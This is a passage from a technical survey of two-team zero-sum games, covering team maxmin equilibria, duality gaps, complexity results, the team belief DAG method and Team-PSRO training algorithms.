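- If neither team is unanimous for 0, a team's payoff is its own number of 1s minus the other team's.
- A team that is unanimous for 0 wins an amount C against a team that is unanimous for 1. Against any other team, it wins a tiny amount for each 1 the other team chooses.

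If everyone chooses 1, a player who switches to 0 alone lowers their team's payoff by 1, while a whole team that switches gains C. The only global equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but a player learns to choose 0 only if all their teammates already choose it together often enough. With ten players per team and C = 2, Xu and colleagues' theorem implies that many self-play methods will never learn this equilibrium if a player's nine teammates initially all choose 0 less than about 1 time in 15. If the players start by choosing at random, all nine choose 0 only 1 time in 512.

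Something similar happened when they trained agents by self-play in MAgent Battle, a combat game on a grid with three agents per team. The agents learned to stay at the edge of the map and attack towards their opponents without advancing. An agent that advances alone has to fight three opponents and usually dies, but three that advance together can win. A researcher who tested the defensive policy by retraining one opponent at a time could easily conclude that it was robust.

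### What a team can guarantee

If its members share a random plan, a team can play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, which guarantees an average payoff of zero. Before each game, the members secretly draw one of the three moves, and if they draw paper, they also agree on who will choose 0.

The teammates can't play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each by randomising independently. If they choose 0 with probabilities p and q, they play rock with probability pq and scissors with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). These are equal only when p + q = 1, and then pq is at most 1/4, so rock can't have probability 1/3.

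The best guarantee with independent choices takes a little algebra. Let s = p + q. The team's average payoff is

- 2s − 3pq − 1 against rock
- 1 − s against paper
- 3pq − s against scissors

The opponents will pick whichever move gives the team the lowest payoff, so the team wants to maximize the lowest of the three payoffs.

1. The payoffs against rock and scissors have an average of (s − 1)/2. If s is 2/3 or less, this average is at most −1/6, so at least one of those moves holds the team to about −0.167 or worse.
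2. If s is above 2/3, consider paper and scissors. For a given s, the payoff against paper is fixed, and the payoff against scissors is highest when pq is as large as possible. This happens when p = q = s/2, which makes the payoff against scissors 3s²/4 − s.
3. As s rises from 2/3, the payoff against scissors rises and the payoff against paper falls. The lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at 3s²/4 = 1. Each teammate therefore chooses 0 with probability 1/√3, or about 0.577.
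4. The payoff against either paper or scissors is then 1 − 2/√3, or about −0.155. Against rock the team earns about 0.309, so the opponents won't choose it.

Sharing a random plan therefore raises the team's guarantee from about −0.155 to 0.

These two guarantees are the values of the team maxmin equilibrium (TME) and the correlated team maxmin equilibrium (TMECor):

TME value = max over x₁, …, x_k of [min over y of u(x₁, …, x_k, y)]

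TMECor value = max over μ of [min over y of u(μ, y)]

Here xᵢ is the policy of teammate i, y is the opposing side's policy, and μ gives the probability of each complete joint plan. In both cases, the opponents know the probabilities but not the outcome of any random draw.

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) for a team facing a single adversary. The teammates can agree on their probabilities in advance, but each randomizes independently, and the team chooses a policy with the highest worst-case payoff. Von Stengel and Koller proved that such a policy is always part of a Nash equilibrium among the individual players, and that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more. The second result holds because the adversary plays a best response at any Nash equilibrium, so the team earns exactly its policy's worst-case payoff, which can't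 be higher than the best worst-case payoff available. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to a class of games with infinitely many strategies.

The probability 1/√3 is irrational, so no program that stores probabilities as fractions can represent this policy exactly. Even the ordinary Nash equilibrium can have this problem. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) constructed a game between two teammates and one adversary in which the only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

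*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) defines the TMECor for games with several moves. Before the game, a device draws a joint plan and tells each teammate what to do at every information set. Computer players could do this with a shared random seed. The seed must stay secret, because opponents who knew it could respond to the plan drawn, and the team would do no better than with its best single policy. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that a source of randomness is usually either private to one player or public to both teams, so a secret shared by one team is an extra assumption.

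When researchers deploy a population of policies, they can draw one member for the whole team before each game, so that its players share a random plan. If they draw separately for each teammate, the players lose that coordination and may play combinations of policies that never occurred in training.

### Communication during play

Celli and Gatti also consider teams that can talk during the game. Each teammate tells a mediator what they have observed, and the mediator recommends an action to each of them. They call the resulting solution the team maxmin equilibrium with a communication device (TMECom). A team with more ways to coordinate can always ignore them, so

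TMECom value ≥ TMECor value ≥ TME value

In one of the paper's examples, the team's three guarantees all differ. An adversary secretly picks one of m actions. One teammate, the spy, sees the choice but has no action to take. Each of the other teammates then picks an action without seeing the adversary's choice or each other's, and the team gets 1 if they all match the adversary and 0 otherwise. With two teammates besides the spy and m = 2, the team can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/4 if the teammates randomize independently, 1/2 if they can correlate their random choices before play, and 1 if the spy can communicate with them during play.

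| Solution | What teammates can share | Team rock-paper-scissors | Spy game |
|---|---|---|---|
| TME | Probabilities agreed in advance | −0.155 | 1/4 |
| TMECor | A random plan drawn before play | 0 | 1/2 |
| TMECom | A random plan and messages during play | 0 | 1 |

If the two teammates choose independently, each matches the adversary half the time. If they share a plan, they always choose the same action, so they both match the adversary half the time. If messages are allowed, the spy tells them the adversary's action. Messages don't help in team rock-paper-scissors because everyone moves at once and nobody has private information to report.

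Celli and Gatti assume a single adversary in all three cases. With two teams, the definitions must also specify how the opponents can coordinate. Carminati and colleagues allow the members of each team to share a random plan in a TMECor but not in a TME.

In Celli and Gatti's worst cases, the value of coordination grows with the size of the game tree. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the ratio of the TMECom value to the TME value can reach half the number of terminal nodes. But in their experiments on random games, the team lost very little by not having a communication device. Random payoffs rarely depend on several players matching exactly, so these results may be a poor guide to games designed to reward teamwork.

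### The advantage of committing last

The order of commitment matters in a zero-sum game between two teams whose members randomise independently, although it makes no difference between two individual players. In team rock-paper-scissors, a team that commits first can guarantee only −0.155. By symmetry, if its opponent commits first, it can earn at least 0.155. The maxmin value is therefore −0.155 and the minmax value is 0.155. The difference of about 0.309 is called the duality gap.

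Von Neumann's minimax theorem fails when teammates act independently, because they can't mix two joint policies. A single player can play rock half the time and scissors half the time, but two teammates who try this without a shared plan will sometimes make different choices, which results in paper. If both sides have shared plans, every mixture is possible, so the theorem holds and the gap between the maximin and minimax values disappears.

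Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, calculated how large the gap can get. For two teams of k players, two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is

2(1 − 2^(1−k))

The gap is 0 for one player per team, 1 for two and 1.5 for three. It approaches 2, the full range of payoffs, as the teams grow. It also approaches 2 when players have more than two actions. In the worst games for large teams, the side that commits last can therefore get almost the maximum payoff.

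The duality gap sets a floor on team exploitability. Whatever policies the two teams use, team A's best response earns at least the minmax value, and team B's best response holds A to the maxmin value or less. The teams' combined incentive to deviate is the difference between A's payoffs in these two cases, so it is never smaller than the duality gap. In team rock-paper-scissors, the gap is 0.309, and team exploitability can't fall below half of that, or about 0.155, if all four players randomise independently. No learning algorithm can do better without giving the teammates a shared plan, so measuring 0.155 after a long training run doesn't indicate a fault in the algorithm.

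A positive gap also means that no global equilibrium exists in independent policies, because a global equilibrium would have zero team exploitability. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) gives another example of a game between two teams that has no equilibrium when players can randomise only privately. Local equilibria always exist, because Nash's theorem applies to the individual players. An algorithm that converges to a local equilibrium may therefore have found the only kind of equilibrium the game has.

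### How much independence can cost

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses the price of uncorrelation, the TMECor value divided by the TME value, to measure how much a team loses when its members play independently. For a team of n − 1 players against a single adversary, where each player has m actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the price is at most m^(n−2), and some games reach this bound.

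One such game is the spy game without the spy. Each of the n − 1 teammates and the adversary picks one of m actions, and the team gets 1 if every teammate matches the adversary's action and 0 otherwise. The team wins with probability 1/m if it shares a plan and 1/m^(n−1) if its members choose independently. With five teammates and ten actions, a team with a shared plan wins one game in ten, while a team choosing independently wins one in 100,000.

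The bound comes from a simple method for turning a shared plan into independent policies:

1. One teammate plays each action as often as it occurs in the shared plan.
2. Every other teammate chooses uniformly among the actions they sometimes play under the shared plan.

If the plan uses a joint action with probability μ, the teammate in step 1 plays their part of it with probability at least μ, and each of the other n − 2 teammates plays theirs with probability at least 1/m. The joint action therefore occurs with probability at least μ/m^(n−2). Since payoffs are never negative, the team keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of its guarantee against every adversary.

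The ratio between the two guarantees may be much smaller than the bound. In team rock-paper-scissors with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the guarantees are 0.5 and about 0.423. Their ratio is about 1.18, while the bound for two teammates with two actions each is 2.

A ratio also depends on the zero point of the payoff scale, so it can help to look at the difference instead. Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in a conference version of their paper, found that independent play can lower the guaranteed payoff of a team of k players by up to 1 − 2^(1−k) if each player has two actions and the opposing team shares its randomness. The matching game reaches this maximum when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. With two teammates, the guarantee falls from 0 to −1/2. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) gives a more general form of this bound for players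 with different numbers of actions and notes that it agrees with Basilico and colleagues' ratio.

A team that reaches an arbitrary Nash equilibrium can do far worse than the TME. Suppose both members of a two-player team in the matching game choose 0 and the adversary chooses 1. The team gets a payoff of 0, and neither teammate can change that alone because the other would still be wrong. The adversary has no reason to switch either, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The team could have guaranteed 1/4 by randomising independently. Basilico and colleagues prove that the ratio between the TME value and the worst equilibrium can be infinite even in a game this small.

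### Choosing the opponent

Sharing a random plan doesn't help an opposing team exploit a fixed policy any further. As in two-player games, at least one best response is always deterministic, so opponents who agree on it in advance don't need to randomise. For example, if a team always plays scissors, its opponents only need to agree to choose 0. The opponents do need to be able to change their policies together.

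A shared plan affects both how well a team can guard against exploitation and how its policy should be judged. In team rock-paper-scissors, a policy that guarantees −0.155 is the best possible for independent teammates, but with a shared plan they could guarantee 0. Anyone reporting that a team policy is close to optimal should therefore state which standard they used.

Communication between teammates during play can make an opponent's fixed policy much more exploitable. Suppose the adversary in the spy game chooses uniformly among ten actions. An opposing team that can't communicate wins one game in ten, however carefully it plans beforehand. If the spy can send messages, the team wins every game.

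Assuming the most coordinated opponents is safe, because a less coordinated team can never win more. However, it can make the adversary too cautious when the actual team is less coordinated. Suppose the adversary in this game also has a safe action that always gives the team 1/2. If the team can communicate, the safe action is best, because the team would win 1 against any other. If the team can't communicate, choosing uniformly among the original ten actions gives it only 1/10. An adversary who wrongly assumes that the team can communicate therefore lets it win five times as much as necessary.

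The rules of the game often determine how much the opposing team should be allowed to communicate. Bridge partners may agree on a system before play but may not whisper to each other during it, so a worst case for bridge should allow planning but not messages. Celli and Gatti describe guards from different security agencies who have the same goal but can't share information. For software, the answer depends on the test, because one program that controls a whole team can pass information between its players unless the researchers prevent it.

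Full coordination is less plausible when the opponents have different interests. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two allies can each cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 2. If they shared a single goal, they would both cooperate and earn 12 in total. But each would rather defect if the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation isn't stable. If a mediator privately recommends actions that neither ally wants to disobey, they can earn at most 10.5 in total on average. A team best response would therefore overstate what these allies could achieve together. Poker players at the same table have even less in common, and the rules forbid them to collude.

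When researchers don't know how well the opponents will coordinate, they can test a policy against several kinds of team. Liu and colleagues do this in MAgent Battle with opponents that range from random players to teams trained to coordinate in different ways. Reporting single-player exploitability next to team exploitability is also useful. If the first is near zero and the second is large, the policy is probably at a local equilibrium, and more training in which players improve one at a time is unlikely to help.

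## How hard the worst case is to compute in team games

Studying the worst case in a team game can mean checking a given policy by finding the team best response to it, finding a Nash equilibrium among the individual players, or finding the policy with the best guarantee. That last policy is the TME if teammates randomise independently and the TMECor if they share a random plan. In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, all three tasks have efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size, but in team games even checking a policy can be intractable.

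### Checking a policy against a team

Suppose one team's policy is fixed and two opponents, Alice and Bob, want the best joint reply. The fixed team acts like chance, so Alice and Bob have no adversary. If they shared all their information, they could solve the game by working up from the leaves of the game tree. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that games with imperfect recall are NP-hard to solve. Alice and Bob's problem is also NP-hard when they see different things, even given the whole game tree.

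NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can efficiently check a proof of a "yes" answer. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give an efficient algorithm for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

Carminati and colleagues give a short proof of the hardness result, following one by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern from 2001. It turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. The puzzle has a list of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. The game works as follows:

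1. Chance picks a clause at random, then one of the three variables in it.
2. Alice sees the variable but not the clause, and answers "true" or "false".
3. Bob sees the clause but neither the variable nor Alice's answer, and names one of the clause's three variables.
4. They win if Bob names the variable Alice saw and her answer makes the clause true.

Alice's policy gives one answer for each variable, so it is a complete set of values for the puzzle. Bob should name a variable whose value under Alice's policy satisfies his clause, if there is one. He matches chance's choice one time in three, so

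best probability of winning = 1/3 × (largest share of clauses that any set of values satisfies)

Alice and Bob can win a third of their games only if the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. An efficient algorithm for computing team best responses would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently, and 3-SAT is as hard as any problem in NP. With 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, the game tree has only 18,000 endings, but Alice alone has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) pure policies.

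The problem is hard because Bob can't see the variable or Alice's answer. If he could, he would always name the right variable, and Alice could consider one variable at a time, giving whichever answer satisfies more of the clauses that contain it. In the actual game, the variable Bob should name depends on Alice's answers for all three variables in his clause, so she can't choose her answers separately.

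Closely approximating a best response can also be hard. If every clause contains three different variables, random answers satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, so some policy wins at least 7/24 of the games. But Johan Håstad's work on 3-SAT implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish games the team can win 1/3 of the time from games it can win barely more than 7/24 of the time. An exploiter in such a game could easily find most of the available gain, but researchers would have no efficient way to tell whether it had missed the rest.

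Once someone finds a good joint reply, a single pass through the game tree confirms how much it wins, which gives a short proof that the policy is weak. Robustness against a team usually has no short proof. If it always did, every "no" answer to a question in NP would have one too, which most researchers doubt. Researchers can still compute exactly how much any one opponent with perfect recall could gain by deviating alone, so they can know a policy's single-player exploitability without knowing its team exploitability.

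### Counting a team's policies

The number of joint policies, which gives a rough idea of how large a search might be, depends on what information the teammates can share. Suppose three teammates each receive one of three private observations and then choose between two actions. If each teammate acts only on their own observation, each has 2³ = 8 pure policies, so the team has 8³ = 512 joint policies. If the teammates pool their observations before acting, there are 3³ = 27 combinations of observations and 2³ = 8 joint actions for each, so the team has 8²⁷ joint policies, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴.

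With n teammates, a actions and o observations each, the two counts are

- acting on private observations: a^(n·o)
- acting on pooled observations: (aⁿ)^(oⁿ)

Liu and colleagues give the pooled formula in their paper on two-team games. It counts the policies available to teammates who share everything they observe, which greatly overstates the number available to players who act only on local observations.

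A team that pools its observations has more possible plans than a team with private observations, but its best plan is easier to find. It can choose the best joint action separately for each of the 27 combinations of observations, which takes 27 × 8 = 216 evaluations. A team with private observations can't split the problem this way, because each player's action after a given observation has to work with everything the others might have seen. Trying all 512 of its plans is still quick, but with 30 possible observations per player there would be 2⁹⁰ plans, or about 10²⁷.

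### When the game comes as rules instead of a tree

Programmers define simulated football by its possible states, the rules for moving between them and what each player observes, rather than by writing out the game tree. If the opposing team's policy is fixed and has a compact description, finding the best joint reply means solving a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a standard model of agents who share a reward but observe different things.

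Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that this problem is NEXP-complete for a finite number of steps, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXP-completeness rules out an efficient algorithm without any unproven assumption.

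Policies can be exponentially large. If a player receives one of three observations at each of ten steps and remembers them all, a policy has to choose an action for each of 88,572 observation histories. With two actions to choose from, the player has 2⁸⁸⁵⁷² pure policies. The written-out game tree would contain all these histories too, so part of the difference between NP and NEXP comes from measuring running time against a description of the game that is much shorter than the tree.

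### Finding a Nash equilibrium

The complexity of finding an equilibrium depends on whether the team faces one player or another team:

| Task | Team against one player | Team against team |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |
| TMECor | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| TME | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

The Nash results are for games in which all players act once, at the same time. The other results are for game trees, and those in the first column assume that the single opponent has perfect recall.

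Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path through a huge network has to end somewhere. CLS, short for continuous local search, is a smaller class in which a solution is also guaranteed because a series of small improvements has to run out. Computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm that solves every problem in either class, but have not proved that none exists.

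*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) proved that finding an equilibrium for a team against one adversary belongs to CLS. Together with an earlier hardness result for games with many players, this made the problem CLS-complete. In their 2025 paper on symmetric equilibria, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that the problem is CLS-complete even with only two teammates.

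These results allow the permitted error to be extremely small, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For larger errors, the 2023 paper gives an efficient approximation scheme. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the adversary's best response to the team's current policy.
2. It adjusts each teammate's probabilities slightly in the direction that improves the team's payoff against that response.
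3. It solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find a policy for the adversary that leaves the teammates as little reason as possible to deviate.
4. It stops if no player could gain more than the permitted error ε by changing policy alone.

The third step is needed because the best response from the first step may be a single predictable action, which the teammates would want to exploit. Each round lowers a smoothed measure of the team's worst-case loss by at least an amount proportional to ε⁴. The number of rounds is therefore at most proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε multiplies this limit by 16. The limit also grows with the size of the payoffs.

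The linear program works because the team's payoff is linear in a single adversary's probabilities. If two adversaries randomise independently, the payoff depends on products of their probabilities, so this argument no longer applies. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the problem is then PPAD-complete, even with two players on each team. It is therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, where the players' interests can conflict in any way.

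The proof constructs a game in which any sufficiently accurate equilibrium gives either a valid setting of a logic circuit or the solution to another problem, and finding one or the other is known to be hard. The permitted error shrinks only as a power of the game's size, so the result rules out an approximation scheme like the one for a single adversary unless P = PPAD (P is the class of problems with efficient algorithms). The result also helps explain an earlier finding that several natural learning algorithms fail to converge in games between two teams of two. It is not yet known whether finding an equilibrium is also hard with a fixed error, such as 1% of the payoff range.

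A Nash equilibrium may not be a robust policy, even where it is easy to approximate. As in the matching game from the previous section, it can give the team far less than the team could have guaranteed, and the members of an opposing team may still gain by changing their policies together.

### Finding the best guarantee

For games between two teams, *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2023) places TMECor in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of questions a computer could answer efficiently if it had a perfect solver for NP problems. It places TME in Σ₂ᴾ, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer could check efficiently with the same solver. Δ₂ᴾ contains NP and is contained in Σ₂ᴾ. Most researchers expect the three classes to differ, in which case TME is harder than TMECor in these games.

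The reason is that a mixture of two shared plans is another shared plan. To test whether a team can guarantee some payoff, an algorithm can pick a shared plan and use the solver to find the opposing team's best response. If the plan does too badly against that response, the algorithm can rule out that plan and many others at once. Carminati and colleagues show that the algorithm needs only a polynomial number of these steps. Independent policies don't mix this way, as team rock-paper-scissors showed. For TME, the proof instead starts from a complete policy and uses the solver to check it against the opposing team's best response.

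A shared plan can therefore improve a team's guarantee and make the best guarantee easier to compute. The hardness results hold even with a fixed number of players and no chance moves. They assume that everyone always knows how many moves have been made. The TME result also allows a tiny error, since the exact policy may need irrational probabilities.

### Tracking what teammates know in common

The team belief DAG (TB-DAG) is an exact method for solving team games in which teammates' information doesn't differ too much. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links with no loops. Carminati and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary coordinator at a poker table who sees the bets but none of the private cards.

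Suppose Alice and Bob are teammates in three-player Kuhn poker with four cards. The coordinator doesn't know Alice's card, so they give her an instruction for every card she might hold, such as "bet with the highest card and check with the other three". Carminati and colleagues call this a prescription. With two actions and four cards, there are 2⁴ = 16 prescriptions. If Alice then bets, the coordinator knows that she has the highest card, and if she checks, the coordinator rules that card out. The game positions that remain possible form the coordinator's belief.

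The coordinator has perfect recall because it never learns anything private that it would later have to forget. Alice and Bob can carry out the coordinator's strategy without a real coordinator. Before the game, they draw one of its complete plans at random, and during play each of them works out what the coordinator would prescribe.

A tree of every possible sequence of beliefs and prescriptions can be enormous. The TB-DAG is smaller because it merges sequences that lead to the same belief, since the team's options from then on are the same. For each team, the number of links is at most

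|H| · (b + 1)^(k + 1)

Here |H| is the number of nodes in the original tree, b is the largest number of actions at any decision, and k measures how much the teammates' information differs. Given everything the team commonly knows at some point in the game, there may be several information sets that the teammates might most recently have been in. Carminati and colleagues define k as the largest number of such sets at any point. The base is b + 1 because the team's plan either assigns one of at most b actions to each of these sets or makes the set unreachable.

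If the teammates always have the same information, k is 1. In three-player Kuhn poker with a team of two, k is twice the number of cards, since either teammate could hold any card. In Texas hold'em between two teams of two, each player could hold any of 1,326 hands, so k could be as high as 2,652. Even with two actions per decision, the bound would then include a factor of 3²⁶⁵³.

Once the TB-DAG is built, the leaves-up calculation works again. Choosing the best prescription at each belief gives an exact team best response to a fixed opposing policy. To find a TMECor, Carminati and colleagues run a variant of CFR+ on both teams' DAGs. The average policies converge to an equilibrium, and each iteration takes time proportional to the number of links in the DAGs.

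An algorithm that avoids this growth entirely is unlikely to exist. In one of Carminati and colleagues' proofs, chance privately gives each of two teammates a number from 1 to m, and each then names a point in a network. They win if they name the same point when their numbers match and two linked points when their numbers differ. They can win every time only if the network contains m points that are all linked to one another, and finding such a group is a standard hard problem even when m is small and the network is large. The team has only 2m information sets but one action for every point in the network, so the difficulty must depend on the number of actions as well as on k.

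The algorithm is efficient if the coordinator forgets only their own past actions. This matches the first section's distinction between hidden actions and private cards. The same restriction doesn't make TME easy to compute, because teammates who randomise independently can't infer each other's random choices.

### How far exact solvers get

Carminati and colleagues compared the TB-DAG with column generation, the leading earlier method. Column generation starts with a few joint plans for each side and solves the game restricted to those plans. It then finds each side's exact best response to that solution, adds it to the available plans and repeats. Computing a team's best response is NP-hard, but commercial optimisation software can often do it quickly.

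The table shows the total time, including setup, to bring the error down to 10⁻⁴. In each game, a team of two plays against one opponent.

| Game | Tree nodes | k | TB-DAG | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |
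| Leduc, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | Over 6 h |

The TB-DAG solved the largest game in under a minute but ran out of memory, at 60 GB, on one whose tree was 39 times smaller. Going from six to eight cards in Kuhn poker makes the tree 2.8 times larger but gives the team's DAG 46 times as many links. Column generation avoids this growth by considering only a few plans at a time. It performs poorly in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where players have many more information sets and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

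Merging beliefs makes a large difference in longer games. In Liar's Dice between two teams of three, where each player has a two-sided die, the original tree has 524,225 nodes. The tree of beliefs and prescriptions has 5.9 billion nodes, while the two teams' DAGs have about 850,000 links in total. The TB-DAG method solved this game in about 15 seconds. The column generation program handles only three-player games, so there is no comparison for larger teams.

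Neither method is close to solving large team games. The biggest tree in these tests has 1.3 million nodes, whereas Rudolph and colleagues computed exact best responses in two-player games with up to 29 billion states. Carminati and colleagues suggest using the DAG while adding plans gradually, as column generation does, but they have not yet built such an algorithm.

### What hardness does not imply for a particular game

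A hardness result describes how hard the most difficult games in a class become as they grow, so it can't show that any particular game is hard. Team rock-paper-scissors between independent teammates belongs to a hard class, but its TME can be found with a page of algebra. Column generation solved 12-card Kuhn poker in 1.4 seconds, even though k is 24 and the TB-DAG method failed. Researchers can calculate k for their game and try both methods on a smaller version before giving up on an exact answer.

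A policy may also be easy to beat even when its worst case is hard to compute, because an opposing team only needs a reply that wins, not the best possible one. In the 3-SAT game, random answers already achieve at least 7/8 of the best possible result on average. In a large game, the hardness results mainly limit what researchers can certify, since they may be able to show that a policy loses to some team but not that it is safe against every team.

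## Algorithms that approximate worst-case team policies

The exact methods in the previous section handled game trees of about a million nodes, far smaller than the game tree of simulated football. In larger games, researchers train teams to approximate best responses and combine them into a policy that should be hard to exploit. Many of these methods extend Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017.

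### How PSRO builds a policy

PSRO works as follows:

1. Give each side a small population of policies, often just one that plays at random.
2. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each side picks one of its policies, and solve it. The solution is a mixture, which gives the probability of picking each policy.
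4. For each side, train a best response to the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 2. Stop when neither new policy earns more than the current mixture.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose both populations contain only rock. The best response is paper. After both sides add it, the solution of the small game is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once both sides add scissors too, the solution is to play each policy a third of the time, and no best response can gain anything.

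If the best responses are exact, PSRO stops only at an equilibrium of the full game, because step 4 searches every possible policy, not just those in the populations. In a finite game it must eventually stop, though it may first have to add every pure policy. This exact version, known as double oracle, dates from 2003. Column generation, from the previous section's comparison, uses the same loop.

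PSRO also provides a measure of its progress. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs of the two best responses in step 4 add up to the NashConv of the current mixtures. If the responses come from reinforcement learning, the sum is a lower bound on NashConv.

Filling in the payoff table can take more games than training the policies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that when each of N players has M policies and each table entry needs K games, a new round of policies requires (M^N − (M − 1)^N) · K games. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry, that is about 3.4 million games, while training one best response usually takes around 10,000. Their method estimates payoffs from the training games instead, and limits the population by dropping a weak policy whenever it adds a new one. Standard PSRO took 6.2 times as long as their method in three-player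 Goofspiel and 1.8 times as long in the two-player version. However, the estimated table is less accurate, which makes it harder to choose the final mixture.

Their experiments did not include team games, where the saving may be smaller. If each team counts as one player, the same formula gives only 19,000 games for ten policies per team, and training a whole team usually takes much longer than training one player.

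### Team-PSRO

*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends PSRO by treating each team as a single player. Each population member is a joint policy for the whole team, and step 4 searches for a team best response. The team draws one joint policy from its mixture before each game, which gives the teammates a shared random plan, so the method's target is a TMECor.

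McAleer and colleagues prove that the method reaches a TMECor if every team best response is exact. They also note that it gives an approximate TMECor if every response is close enough to the best. Suppose each trained response earns within ε of a true team best response, and the algorithm stops when the two responses' combined gain is s. Then

Team exploitability ≤ ε + s/2

The algorithm measures s as it runs, but ε usually cannot be measured in a large game, so a small s may only mean that the training was weak. The only known limit on how many rounds the method needs is the number of pure joint policies.

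The paper's small experiments used four-player Kuhn poker with 13 cards, which has 566,280 possible endings, and a version of Liar's Dice with two-sided dice, which has 4,080. In both games, the researchers computed exact team best responses with integer programming, so these experiments test the PSRO loop but not learned responses. The method outperformed fictitious team play, which responds to the opponents' average policy over all earlier rounds.

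A variant called mix-and-match lowered exploitability in fewer rounds. It combines teammates' policies from different best responses, so ten joint policies for a two-player team become 100. Evaluating the extra combinations made it slower overall in these small games, where best responses are quick to compute.

McAleer and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well the loop worked. They write that it finished in very few rounds in every game they tested, but in discussing limitations they say that progress in Kuhn poker levels off indefinitely, even with exact best responses. A long plateau is compatible with their proof, which guarantees that the method will eventually converge but not that each round will help.

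For simulated football, the best responses were trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. During training, MAPPO uses a second network that takes every player's information as input and estimates how well the team is doing, but during play each player acts only on what it can see. Each team had four trained players and a goalkeeper controlled by the game. In the main experiment, a player could see its own team, the ball and the three nearest opponents. Each algorithm was trained for 1.5 billion steps.

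Team-PSRO beat self-play on Elo rating, on goal difference against the built-in opponents and in matches between populations. Mix-and-match did better still, because in football training took much longer than evaluating the extra combinations. The researchers did not estimate exploitability, since they expected approximate best responses to be inaccurate in a game this complex. The results show that the method produces strong teams, but not how much those teams could lose to an opponent trained to beat them.

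Because exact team best responses are very hard to find, McAleer and colleagues suggest that resisting a trained exploiter may be a reasonable goal. This standard is practical but depends heavily on the exploiter. KataGo, for example, learned to beat each exploiter it trained against but still lost to the next one.

### Why self-play stalls

Team rock-paper-scissors shows how players who each improve their own policy can end up with a poor team policy. Both teammates choosing 0 is rock, both choosing 1 is scissors, and different choices are paper. Suppose all four players choose 0 with the same probability p, and one of them considers raising it slightly. Her team's payoff changes at the rate

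−3p² + 3p − 1 = −3(p − 1/2)² − 1/4

This is negative for every p, so she chooses 0 less often. The other three players do the same, and eventually everyone always chooses 1. Both teams are then playing scissors, the local equilibrium described earlier. When Xu and colleagues ran self-play on this game, it ended at scissors and stayed there.

The result can be different if the opponents are fixed at scissors while a team learns to beat them. If one teammate chooses 0 with probability q, the other's payoff from choosing 0 more often changes at the rate 3q − 1. This is positive when q is above 1/3, so two teammates who start by flipping coins will learn to play rock. Teammates who start by always playing scissors won't, because either one would lose by switching alone.

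PSRO has to train each best response from scratch. Xu and colleagues found that if it continued from the previous policy instead, it got stuck at scissors, as self-play did. They also proved that, in their game with larger teams, learning against a fixed opponent succeeds from more starting policies than self-play does, but still fails from some.

### Fictitious Cross-Play

Starting from scratch every round wastes most of what a team has already learned. Xu and colleagues designed Fictitious Cross-Play (FXP) to avoid this for the policy they intend to use, while still training fresh opponents to find its weaknesses. In each round:

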